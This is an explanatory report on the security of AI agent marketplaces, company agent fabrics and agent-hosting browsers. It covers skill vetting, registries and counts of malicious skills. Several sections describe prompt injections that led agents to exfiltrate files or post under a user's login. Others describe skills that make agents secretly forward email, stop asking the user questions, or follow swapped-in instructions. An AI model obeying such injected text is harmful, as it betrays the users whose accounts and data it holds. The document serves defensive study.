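# Security of agent marketplaces, company agent networks and browsers that host many AI agents

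## What are agent marketplaces, agent fabrics and browsers that host agents?

An AI agent is a language model in a loop. The model reads input and chooses an action, ordinary software carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that also covers physical robots, but the agents discussed here are all software. Companies now publish agents and agent parts for others to use, link agents in corporate networks, and run them in web browsers, where they act through accounts that a person has already signed in to. Agents with different owners therefore work side by side, and a bad agent or message may affect the other agents as well as the person they all work for.

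### Tools, skills, marketplaces and fabrics

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as a flight search or a command that updates a customer record. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a particular kind of task. Loading a skill changes what the agent decides to do. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, gives examples of both in its *Agent Fabric Release Notes* for 2026. One of its products turns the operations of a company's existing programming interfaces into tools. In October, MuleSoft also released a skill that guides agents through applying a policy, which is a rule for traffic to those interfaces.

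An agent marketplace is a catalogue from which people or agents obtain agents, skills or tools that others made. MuleSoft's Trusted MCP catalogue is a deployed example. In August 2026 it gained connectors for Wix, WordPress.com, Intercom and several other online services. It is a narrow example because one vendor runs the catalogue and these connectors are tools for well-known business products, not whole agents listed by strangers.

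An agent fabric is an organisation's internal layer for registering its agents, letting them find one another and routing work between them. MuleSoft sells one under the name Agent Fabric. Salesforce describes the product's registry as "the central catalog where every AI agent or tool" can appear for developers or other agents to discover. Scanners fill the registry by searching other vendors' platforms, including ServiceNow, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Components called brokers route the work. Since July 2026, developers have been able to lay out a broker's work as a graph, leaving some steps to a language model, such as judging how severe a support ticket is, and fixing others in advance.

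Listing an agent in the registry does not give the fabric control over it. In October MuleSoft removed the policy tab for agents and tool servers behind certain third-party gateways because it cannot apply policies there. Before that, the tab showed a button that returned an error. ServiceNow also offers a fabric, called Action Fabric.

An agent-hosting browser runs agents itself or gives agents access to its pages, sessions and tools. In Google Chrome, for example, the auto browse feature lets Gemini, Google's AI model, carry out multi-step tasks such as filling in a long form. In December, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google had extended the feature to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India.

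MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects agents to tools in outside systems. A2A (Agent2Agent) connects agents to each other so they can hand over tasks. WebMCP connects an agent visiting a web page to the page's own tools. Snyder, writing for ServiceNow, calls MCP and A2A open standards or protocols. WebMCP is still a proposed standard, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, although that app already uses it.

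### Where a browser agent runs

Agents that do the same job can have very different access depending on where they run. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) classifies web-use agents on this basis, distinguishing agents in a browser extension, agents that start a clean browser on the user's machine, and agents in a remote browser. Products released since then require two more categories, one for agents that the browser's maker builds in and one for agents on another company's server.

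Auto browse is built into Chrome. McNeal calls it cloud-based, while 9to5Google (2026) reported that the actions happen on the user's device. Both are right, since the model runs in Google's cloud and the clicks happen in the user's own Chrome. The clicks matter more for security because they carry the user's cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise a signed-in visitor. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* confirms that the agent can use every site the user can, including signed-in ones, and that it works across open tabs. With permission, Google's password manager will also sign the agent in to further sites without showing Gemini the password, but the agent still has access to the account once it is signed in.

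An extension can reach about as much, but its limits come from a different source. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an add-on that lets Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work in Gmail, Salesforce or a company's internal tools through the user's existing Chrome profile. At installation, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change all data on all websites and read browsing history from every signed-in device. Codex then applies narrower rules. By default, it asks before using each new website, and it asks every time it wants the browsing history. The user therefore relies on OpenAI's software for any limits finer than Chrome's broad, one-time permission. Uploading local files needs a separate setting.

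A separate local browser starts without the user's usual sessions. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI would close Atlas, its standalone browser for agents, on 9 August 2026 and move its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app. The browser inside that app keeps its own state and does not use the Chrome profile, so a user has to sign in again there (OpenAI, *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*).

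Starting with a clean browser removes saved cookies, but it doesn't protect files on the computer if the agent can read them. Shapira and colleagues tested Browser Use, an agent that launches a fresh local browser, on a website they had built. They asked it only to summarise a page, but a comment planted on the page led it to open a system file on the computer and send the contents to a server the researchers controlled. This result concerns one product in 2025 and isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's app.

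An agent in a remote browser can't reach the user's disk. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer and uses none of the tabs, history, saved passwords or sign-ins on the user's device, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user types credentials into a form that passes them to the remote browser without showing them to the model. The session then stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so a remote browser that starts with no signed-in accounts can accumulate many.

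Isolation does not protect those accounts. In a test of Operator, an earlier remote agent from OpenAI, Shapira and colleagues signed in to their test site, asked for a summary, and told the agent to handle the job "end-to-end" while the user went for coffee. Text on the page induced Operator to post an embarrassing comment under the user's login. When they left out the "end-to-end" wording, they found it much harder to make Operator post without asking first.

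A single task can also move to a different browser partway through. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can hand web tasks to Chrome, normally uses the local browser with all its sign-ins. Google explains that if the user switches the computer off, Spark may continue in a remote browser, where the task stops at the first sign-in page until the user takes over. Any description of what the agent can reach therefore needs to specify the stage of the task.

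Last, an agent may run on another company's server, which the browser or one of its agents contacts. This agent holds none of the user's cookies. It has whatever the caller sends, plus whatever its own operator lets it use, which could be a lot. The caller sees only the replies, not how the agent produced them. In MuleSoft's fabric, for instance, a broker that calls an outside agent over A2A can receive a task with a status, such as working or waiting for input, and eventually an output.

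### Terms from computer security

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the web page together and cannot reliably tell them apart. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the primary new threat to all browsers with agents, and points out that it can appear in an advertisement frame or a user review on an otherwise legitimate site. Shapira and colleagues reported success rates of 80 to 100 per cent across their attacks on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

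Their finding about where agents run should remain true for longer. Misleading summaries, endless loops and unwanted redirections threatened agents wherever they ran. Only extensions, which inherit the permissions a user has already given to a site, risked switching on a camera without permission.

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. A recipe page cannot read the webmail in the next tab, but an agent may read both because people want it to work across sites. Parker warns that a compromised agent with access to arbitrary sites could in effect bypass Chrome's isolation of websites, with severe results in a local browser where the user is signed in to many accounts.

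A principal is the person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action takes place. When an agent buys a ticket, the principal is normally the user, not the company that wrote the agent. Delegation means passing a task, and some authority to perform it, from one principal or agent to another.

A capability is an unforgeable token that permits one specific kind of action, such as buying one ticket on one date below a set price. A signed-in session gives much broader access, because whoever controls it can do almost anything the account allows. Documentation for agents often uses "capability" in its everyday sense. For example, A2A agents publish a self-description called an agent card, which includes a list of capabilities, as Du and colleagues note, but that list only advertises what the agent can do and grants no permissions.

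A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Shapira and colleagues demonstrated this clearly with Do Browser, an extension-based agent. Instructions on a web page caused it to post a false confession of theft to the user's Twitter account. The attacker never had access to the account and relied on the agent's access instead.

### An example with four owners

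Suppose an employee has to visit a client in another city. Her browser runs a calendar agent from her company's fabric and a flight-booking agent that she got from a marketplace. She asks for a flight that fits around her meetings. The booking agent requests her free days from the calendar agent, which looks them up through her work account and returns them. The booking agent then sends the dates and her name to the airline's agent, which runs on the airline's servers and returns fares and conditions. When she approves a fare, the booking agent books the flight through her signed-in airline account and pays with a company card.

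Four organisations own the agents and the browser: the employee's company, the travel agent's publisher, the browser's maker and the airline. The marketplace and the companies that supply the language models also affect the result.

| Part | Who controls it | What that party wants protected |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the accounts | The employee | Her passport and payment details, her private accounts, and her name on bookings she did not ask for |
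| Calendar agent and fabric | Her employer | Client names, confidential meetings, the travel budget, internal systems |
| Browser | The browser's maker, within settings the employer may impose | Saved passwords, the separation between websites, the user's control over what runs |
| Travel agent | Its publisher | Its code and instructions, its signing keys, its reputation |
| Marketplace | The marketplace operator | Accurate listings and the trust of buyers |
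| Airline's agent | The airline | Other passengers' records, its pricing, its seats against false bookings |
| Language models | The model suppliers | Their service against abuse, and the data that customers send through it |

These interests conflict in ordinary use, even without an attacker. The travel agent could find better flights if it knew why the employee was travelling and how firm the meeting date was. Her employer would rather it knew neither, and the airline could use the same facts to charge more. The table omits the strangers who write hotel reviews, forum posts and advertisements. Their text enters the travel agent's model whenever the agent opens a page that contains it.

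Most of the parts already exist. Customers can use Chrome's built-in agent, OpenAI's extension, and OpenAI's local and remote browsers, though Google still labels auto browse experimental and warns that its safeguards guarantee nothing. Companies are using agent fabrics that support MCP and A2A. Installing the Codex extension in a copy of Chrome that has auto browse puts agents from two publishers in one profile, but sharing a profile does not mean they can exchange tasks.

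Agents also work in swarms, mostly outside the browser. In a swarm, many agents work at once and can affect one another through messages or shared resources. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes two from early 2026: Gas Town, which organised dozens of coding agents to monitor one another's work, and Moltbook, a discussion forum that admits only bots.

Browsers in which agents from a fabric and a marketplace cooperate are still at the research stage. *WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype similar to the travel example, in which a fictional airline publishes a travel agent that users run themselves, with simulated purchases. Nobody appears to have measured a browser that runs an open swarm of agents from many publishers.

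## How does an agent get from its publisher into a running browser?

The agents in the travel example would reach the employee by three routes. She downloads the travel agent as a package and runs it herself. The airline's agent stays on the airline's servers, and her browser only sends it messages. Her company's fabric selects the calendar agent for her from its own registry. On each route, somebody has to publish the agent, list it, find it, check it, give it permission, connect it to a model and tools, run it and update it. Who does each step determines who sees her data, who pays for the computing and who can change the agent's behaviour after she has approved it.

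### Publishing and updating

OpenAI's plugin directory is an example of the early steps that is already in use. A plugin contains skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both, and people use it in ChatGPT and Codex, which can also operate browsers. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the publisher proves its identity as a person or business and uploads a ZIP file. If the plugin connects to a server, the publisher also places a token on the server's domain to prove control of it. Automated scans then check the listing, the skills and the tools. For plugins with a server, OpenAI's review team also asks for a test account, a video, five cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. After approval, the publisher chooses when the plugin goes live.

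Updates with new skills or a new listing require another ZIP, which goes through its own checks and review. Tools on the publisher's server can change without a new ZIP. OpenAI scans the server daily, and changes that pass go live automatically. If a scan flags a change to an existing tool, the previously approved description stays in use.

An earlier rule was stricter. A reply in the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* explained that a new tool description had not appeared in ChatGPT because OpenAI stored the descriptions as a reviewed snapshot, and any change needed a new version and another review. But the rule froze only the descriptions. A reply in another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, pointed out that tool calls still went to the publisher's live server. The publisher could therefore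 change what the server did with a user's data without changing the text OpenAI had reviewed.

Chrome has a simpler system. *Turn your best AI prompts into one-click tools in Chrome* (Ismail, 2026) announced skills, which are essentially saved prompts that Gemini applies to the page in the active tab. Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience* describes a built-in library of ready-made skills that users can adapt.

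In these examples a person picks the plugin or skill, but an agent can also search for one itself. In June, GitHub (2026) released an agent finder for Copilot, its coding assistant. The user describes a task, and the finder returns a ranked list of agents, skills and tools that Copilot can load on demand.

### Downloading, calling and matching

The downloaded travel agent runs in the employee's runtime, the software that executes the agent. The runtime handles her data, but if the model is hosted, its supplier also sees whatever goes into the prompt. She or her employer pays for the model. The publisher can offer a new version later, but the runtime determines whether it replaces the old one automatically.

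The airline's agent instead runs on the airline's own servers. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes the usual sequence for calling such an agent over A2A. The calling agent first needs an address. A2A does not define how to find one, so it may come from a standard location on the provider's website, a registry or the caller's own settings. The caller then fetches the agent card and puts its free-text fields into a model's input. The model uses that text to decide whether to call the remote agent, so a dishonest card could carry a prompt injection before any work starts. If the caller goes ahead, the remote agent does the task and returns a result. The airline sees everything in the request, pays to run the agent, and can change its model or instructions at any time without changing the card.

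In a fabric, an orchestrator splits up a job and finds an agent for each part. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes an orchestrator that searched a registry on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, for one that could check employment law. The search returned only agents with "published" status, leaving out drafts and deprecated agents. This lets the company retire an agent by changing its status, although an orchestrator that had saved the agent's address might still reach it unless another control blocked the call. Google describes a registry for companies that also pins tools to fixed versions and enforces rules on where agents may send traffic.

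| Route | Who sees the data | Who pays for the computing | Who can change the behaviour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded package | The user's runtime, the model supplier if the model is hosted, and any service the agent calls | The user or her employer | The publisher, through a new version; operators of outside services, at any time |
| Remote agent | The remote operator and its suppliers, for everything the caller sends | The remote operator, who may charge for it | The remote operator, at any time |
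| Agent matched by a fabric | The employer's systems and whoever operates the chosen agent | Usually the employer | The agent's owner, within the employer's rules on versions and status |

A single task can use all three routes. Even if the employee downloads the travel agent to her computer, it has to send her travel dates to the airline to get a fare.

### How WebAgents runs a stranger's package

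WebAgents, a prototype that Fenoglio and colleagues published in November 2026, is meant to make downloading an agent safe when the user does not know the publisher. Its central rule is that a package may describe what it needs but cannot grant itself any permissions.

The package is a single archive file containing a workflow, written skills, the expected formats of inputs and outputs, and a list of the tools and other resources the agent requires. An interpreter in the user's runtime, which runs on the open-source agent program OpenClaw, reads all of this as data. The package can't include Python code, shell scripts or compiled programs.

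The runtime takes the package from a web address or a local file, or finds it through a link on the publisher's website. It opens the archive without running the workflow and checks its hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The runtime also checks the publisher's digital signature. The signature ties the contents to a signing key but doesn't show that the key's owner is honest, so the runtime keeps a separate list of keys it accepts.

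The package next needs permission to use tools and personal information. A literature-review package might require "scholarly search", but this requirement doesn't give it access to the network. If the user agrees, the runtime connects the requirement to one particular tool, such as a search of Crossref, a database of academic publications. The package cannot choose other web addresses, file paths or commands. Similarly, a travel package can require a passenger profile, but the user chooses which profile to provide, and the package never contains it.

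The runtime then writes these decisions into a Run Plan, which lists the exact package, its signer, the permissions, the chosen model, the approved tools and any personal resources. It hashes the whole plan so that later changes can be detected. The task, such as finding a flight on Thursday, goes into a separate record linked to the plan.

The runtime checks everything again just before execution, because otherwise somebody could show the employee one program and run another. Suppose she approved the travel agent on Monday, and by Tuesday the package in storage has changed or she has stopped trusting the publisher's key. The plan no longer matches, so the runtime refuses to run the agent rather than silently switching to a new version.

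During the run, model calls go only to the model named in the plan, and tool calls go through a broker that allows only the approved connections. The runtime also limits tokens, calls and time. It enforces these limits outside the prompt, so text that the model reads cannot change them.

Fenoglio and colleagues ran three packages (a meeting planner, a literature review and the fictional airline's travel agent) on both a local model, Qwen3-30B, and a hosted one, GPT-5.6 Luna. All six runs finished without changes to the packages. The literature review took about 25 minutes on the local model. On the hosted model it took 7 minutes and cost about 20 cents. Under this design, the user either pays for the hosted model or waits longer for the local one. The security checks added little time, with medians ranging from 59 milliseconds for the meeting planner to 489 milliseconds for the travel agent.

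### The enforcement test

The researchers tested the checks with 716 violations, which they produced from 61 templates for breaking the system's rules. They also made 295 harmless controls that followed the same paths without the violation, since a system that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. WebAgents blocked all 716 violations and accepted all 295 controls.

They then removed one protective component at a time and reran the suite. The last column below shows the share of each kind of violation that the system still blocked without the component meant to stop it.

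| Kind of violation | Number | Component removed | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered package | 191 | Package verification | 48.7% |
| Untrusted publisher | 14 | Publisher trust check | 14.3% |
| Missing, denied or expired consent | 34 | Authorisation | 47.1% |
| Requirements the runtime cannot meet | 85 | Compatibility check | 76.5% |
| Changes after the plan was final | 55 | Recheck before execution | 30.9% |
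| Use of unapproved models or tools | 80 | Runtime control of calls | 30.0% |
| Malformed or inconsistent output | 196 | Output validation | 17.9% |
| Overspending of tokens, calls or time | 61 | Resource limits | 18.0% |

Every violation that the weakened system failed to block met the success criterion that the researchers had set for it in advance, such as getting a tampered package into a finished plan. Some components also overlap in what they block. Without the recheck before execution, the system still blocked 18 of the 34 consent violations (52.9 per cent). It missed the other 16, in which consent had expired or no longer matched the run.

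These results are good evidence that each component is necessary. The perfect score is weaker evidence that the system would stop attackers, because the researchers derived the violations from guarantees the system already declared. They also found and fixed a fault in how it charged for usage during development. This is a sensible way to test whether software follows its own rules, but an attacker would look for cases the rules missed.

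The suite also replaced the models, outside services, internet name lookups and PDF reader with simulated versions. It covered the meeting planner and the literature review but not the travel agent. It assumed that the user's runtime was trustworthy, but a compromised runtime could ignore the plan.

Even a perfect runtime would not fully solve prompt injection, because a malicious instruction can still misuse a capability that the user has approved. If the employee lets the travel agent buy tickets, text on a hotel page might cause the model to buy the wrong one. The package, the tool and the spending would all match the plan, and cancelling the run afterwards would not undo the purchase.

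### Open directories and platform catalogues

WebAgents needs the address of a package or of the website that offers it. It has no way to search for, say, an agent that can book flights, so users still need some kind of directory.

One company controls a platform catalogue. OpenAI, for example, decides which plugins enter its directory and which updates go live. The company can turn away fraudulent publishers and handle complaints in one place, but it can also charge for access, favour its own agents or shut out a competitor. In an open directory, publishers don't need one company's approval. Buyers have more choice, but they also have to decide whose listings and checks to trust.

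Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is an open design for finding agents and tools. A publisher puts a file describing its agents and tools on its own domain, discovery services index the file, and agents search those services in plain language. Hugging Face's *Agentic Resource Discovery* (2026) presents ARD as a draft specification, and Microsoft lists Google, Nvidia, Salesforce and ServiceNow among the companies developing it. GitHub's agent finder already uses it. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that ARD does not make a listing safe. The operator of each discovery service decides what to include, the client makes its own checks, and the score attached to a search result measures only relevance.

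Publishing can therefore be open even if a few services handle most searches. Jennifer Marsman, a Microsoft engineer quoted by InfoQ (2026), expects many discovery services that differ in what they index, whom they serve and how they rank results. But if most agents end up using the same two or three services, the companies that run those services will have much of the power that app stores have now.

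NANDA, a project led from MIT, began with a plan for billions or trillions of agents. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argued that the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into network addresses, would be too slow for them. It proposed a small central index with a signed record of at most 120 bytes for each agent. The record points to a longer signed document, AgentFacts, which describes the agent's abilities and gives its current network addresses. The publisher can host AgentFacts anywhere and update it without changing the index. An address might remain valid for several hours or for only 30 seconds.

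The index could also include agents from company stores. It would list some directly and, for others, only send the searcher to the store. Raskar and colleagues called this arrangement a quilt. They rated several parts as unfinished, including private lookups and fast switching between addresses.

A year later, *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026) proposed limiting the index to publishers who can't use DNS to announce their agents. Examples include a bakery that owns a domain but relies on a hosting company, and a person with only an email address. A company that already publishes a catalogue on its own domain does not need NANDA. The draft also dropped the idea of one registry passing a search on to another, and excluded searching by ability. The employee could use this index to locate a particular publisher's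 travel agent, but not to find out which travel agents exist.

The narrower version is easier to build, and a working implementation exists, but WebAgents does not use it yet. Fenoglio and colleagues, who include two of NANDA's authors, propose linking an AgentFacts document to the exact version and hash of a package. The browser would still make its own checks and ask for consent.

*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a middle option between the open web and a platform catalogue, in which several organisations can run parts of the system under common admission rules. A Registrar checks that a publisher controls the identity it claims. A central service called the Root accepts or rejects each version of the agent's listing and signs the accepted ones. Discovery nodes then answer searches only in the fields they are authorised to cover, so a node for manufacturing agents cannot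 start listing medical ones. A committee can suspend a Registrar or a Discovery node and record the decision on a blockchain. New versions replace old ones, and revoked agents should disappear from search once the nodes have synchronised.

Xu's prototype registered about 5,000 agents and other resources on one computer and made them visible to every Discovery node in 21 to 24 seconds. In a separate test across three machines, 2,000 resources took a median of 488 seconds. The two tests used different software and settings, so the difference doesn't measure how much the network slowed registration. Neither test shows whether agents that found each other this way could work together safely. Xu also describes three applications, in online shopping, data checking and scientific research, but these have passed only offline checks. OpenAgenet does not protect against prompt injection or malicious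 tools, and anyone who took over the Root's signing key could produce listings that looked genuine.

All of these designs still require trusting somebody. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compared NANDA with other systems, including Microsoft's company directory Entra Agent ID, and described trade-offs between central control, company governance and the resilience of a distributed system. For the employee, a platform catalogue is probably the safer choice today, because the open directories mostly establish who published an agent and leave it to others to determine what the agent does.

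### Should the browser be the host at all?

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) argues that agents should avoid the browser when they can. Tham works for Unbrowse AI, which makes the alternative that the paper tests.

The paper argues that agents waste effort by repeating each other's work when they use websites through a browser. Each agent has to load the page, work out what the buttons do and try again when something fails. Most of what a page displays arrives through internal programming interfaces, the requests that the site's own scripts send to its servers. An agent that knows those requests can skip the page. Unbrowse monitors the traffic while agents browse, works out the requests and publishes them in a shared index. An agent checks its own saved requests first, then the shared index, and opens a browser only if both fail.

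Across 94 websites, a saved route took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for an automated browser. The browser followed a script that specified where on the page to look, so an agent that had to work out the page with a language model would probably be slower. But the sites came from Unbrowse's own index, and the tasks only retrieved information. On 20 sites that were new to the index, the median first visit took 8.2 seconds because Unbrowse had to open a browser and learn the route. Tham and colleagues estimate that a popular route saves enough time to make up for this delay after three to five uses.

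The advantage shrinks on websites with strong bot detection. The median speed-up was 6.8 times on sites without significant detection and 2.1 times on the nine with strong protection. The researchers did not test sites that block all traffic from outside a browser, where saved routes would fail. Some logins also need a person to complete them.

A shared route adds a security risk because a stranger specifies where to send a request that may carry the user's credentials. Unbrowse keeps the credentials on the user's machine and checks the structure of each route before publishing it. Tham and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could pass this check and later redirect requests to a malicious server. Unbrowse's skills also include generated program code, which WebAgents packages cannot contain.

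The main argument for running agents in a browser is that the browser can control what they do. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) points out that such a browser is both the user's window onto the web and the place where the agent acts, so it can compare the origin of a piece of data with the origin of the page about to receive it. With *ceLLMate* (2025), a Chrome extension, website developers describe what the requests to their site do, and the browser blocks those that the user's task does not call for. In its developers' tests, language models chose the right rules for a task more than 94 per cent of the time, but this figure does not measure the share of attacks blocked. A program that calls a website's internal interfaces from outside the browser bypasses both checks unless its own runtime recreates them.

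Separating clicking through pages from holding the user's authority resolves much of this dispute. Tham and colleagues have good evidence that clicking is slow, at least for looking things up. They have not shown that something other than the browser should hold the user's sign-ins and decide what an agent may do with them, and Unbrowse itself still runs Chrome to learn new routes. WebAgents avoids the clicking and leaves that control with the browser. Its travel agent calls the airline's flight search directly, but only through a connection that the user has approved in the browser.

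## What can a malicious or altered listing do, and can a marketplace catch it?

Working out what a listed skill or agent will do is much harder than finding out who published it. Nearly all measurements so far cover skills, mostly for coding agents such as Codex. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count of whole agents, such as the travel agent in the example. Attackers began publishing malicious skills within three months of the format's launch in October 2025.

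### Why skills are hard to vet

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with the plugins that ChatGPT offered in 2023 and 2024. Each plugin declared a fixed list of operations, ran on its publisher's server, and went through a mandatory review. A skill is a folder on the user's computer, with its instructions in a file called SKILL.md. The large community marketplaces don't require a security review.

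Reviewers can search ordinary software for dangerous commands, but the dangerous part of a skill may be a sentence such as "complete the setup before you start", which is harmful only if the setup is. Defences against prompt injection usually try to separate instructions from data, but a skill consists of instructions. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds that the software running a skill typically passes the skill's text to the model as if the user had written it.

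In many set-ups, a skill's scripts also run with all the user's permissions, and one approval lasts indefinitely. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers ran real ransomware through a skill. After a single approval, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Some runtimes restrict skills more tightly, but the format does not require skills to declare what access they need, so it is difficult to tell whether the restrictions are adequate.

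A skill can also fetch new instructions from the internet whenever it runs, so the text a reviewer approves may be only part of what the agent follows.

### How many skills are malicious?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both sites mainly index skills from public repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub, and neither vets them.

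The researchers searched the scripts for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads saved passwords, and used GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions in the prose. This left 4,287 candidate skills. They ran each in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials as bait, and recorded what it did to files and the network. They found suspicious behaviour in 762 skills. Two researchers examined these separately and called a skill malicious only when both judged it at least probably so. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16 per cent of the collection.

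The true number is higher than 157, but it is hard to say by how much. The researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that about 2 per cent were attacks they had missed, which would add roughly 80 across all the candidates. Another 93 per cent contained code that waits for a condition that never arose during the test. The researchers did not establish how many of those would have done harm, but if most would, the total would be closer to 4,000 than to 157.

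Most of the confirmed skills were built to obtain data. In 110 of the 157, the skill downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's other instructions, and many of these also collected credentials. Another 16 tried to take control of the agent through instructions alone. One email skill made the agent secretly copy messages to the attacker. A skill posing as a connector for Slack, the workplace chat service, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Across all 157 skills, 84 per cent of the individual problems were in SKILL.md, where a scanner that reads only scripts would miss them.

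ClawHub, the public marketplace for the agent program OpenClaw, looks much worse. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a check by the security company Snyk that found 76 malicious skills among 3,984. This share, 1.9 per cent, is twelve times what Liu and colleagues confirmed. The paper also cites Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, which counted 1,184 malicious skills uploaded in a single campaign, known as ClawHavoc. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in early February.

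The 1,184 can't be converted to a percentage because there is no matching total. ClawHub now lists more than 64,000 skills but was probably far smaller at the time. The gap between 0.16 and 1.9 per cent likely has several causes. Attackers upload to ClawHub deliberately, whereas the sites that Liu and colleagues crawled collected whatever was on GitHub. Liu and colleagues also counted a skill only if it misbehaved within a minute while they watched.

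The share of malicious skills also depends heavily on a few people. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81 per cent of them. One attacker with a template can quickly multiply a marketplace's share, and a single clean-up can bring it down again. Li and colleagues cite an even larger figure, that 26.1 per cent of 42,447 skills had at least one security vulnerability. That figure includes careless mistakes as well as attacks, so it does not measure the share of skills that are malicious.

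### How bad listings gain trust

None of these shares measures the risk to a particular user, which depends on which skills that user chooses to install. Attackers put a lot of effort into influencing that choice.

Many malicious listings use a familiar name. One actor produced 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, each imitating a different brand. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of reassurance, including a promise that the user's credentials were never transmitted, next to a command that downloaded and ran the attacker's code.

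A more recent campaign, which the security company AIR discovered and calls TrojanPony, copied skills instead of brands. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July. These copies installed a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. They kept the functions of the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them.

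Popularity is also easy to fake. GitHub users can star a repository, and people often treat the number of stars as a recommendation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) that five malicious TrojanPony repositories had 2,482 stars between them, a number AIR suspects the attacker inflated. Stars also belong to a whole repository, so a new skill added to a popular one appears to share them. These cases show attackers manipulating the signals that rankings use, but not how far a listing rose in search results or how many people installed it for that reason.

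Sometimes an attacker takes over a genuine publisher's account. In the TrojanPony campaign, the attacker used a stolen GitHub access token to put malicious files into 20 repositories belonging to real developers. Anyone who checked the developer's name and history would have found nothing wrong.

A skill written in good faith can also become dangerous through something it depends on. AIR found 925 live skills that drew software or prompts from dead links, whose addresses anyone could register. AIR registered the addresses and, by its own count, gained control of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. These figures appear in *Partnering with Air* by Sequoia, an investor in the company. SiliconANGLE reported that AIR has also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of those sources may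 be harmless, but whoever controls one could change what an agent does.

Other attackers invent a dependency. In 86 per cent of the ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues collected, the visible task was harmless but required the user or agent to first install another program, which was the malware.

### Content that changes after approval

In June 2026, AIR showed that approval means little if a skill relies on an outside page. It wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. AIR proposed adding the skill to a marketplace repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers (The Hacker News, 2026).

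The skill instructed the agent to set up Stitch by following documentation at a web address that resembled a Google one. AIR owned the address, which at first led to the real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and Nvidia, and those used by the directory skills.sh, passed the skill. Once people had installed it, AIR left the skill unchanged but replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent could.

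AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of all of them. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and AIR was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills when it made them. The evidence for the method is stronger. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission on GitHub and read the file, which was still in the marketplace's repository in late September. He found no malicious line in it. The file instructed the agent to treat the linked documentation as authoritative and to handle installation without troubling the user. As he points out, a well-meaning author might write the same instructions, and the only thing wrong with these was the address they linked to.

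Attackers have also changed the skills themselves. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs, a security research group, had found dozens of variants of cloned skills. The attackers first published working copies of existing skills, then added code that stole credentials. One family had 1.7 million downloads. Li and colleagues describe what appears to be the same campaign, which ran throughout July and collected passwords and access keys from developers' computers and automated build servers. Build servers often install the same software repeatedly, so probably far fewer than 1.7 million people were affected.

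A skill can also mislead reviewers without changing, by hiding instructions from them. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills for a series of reports, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covered this technique in October. Liu and colleagues found instructions in comments that do not appear on a formatted page and in invisible characters that a model can still read.

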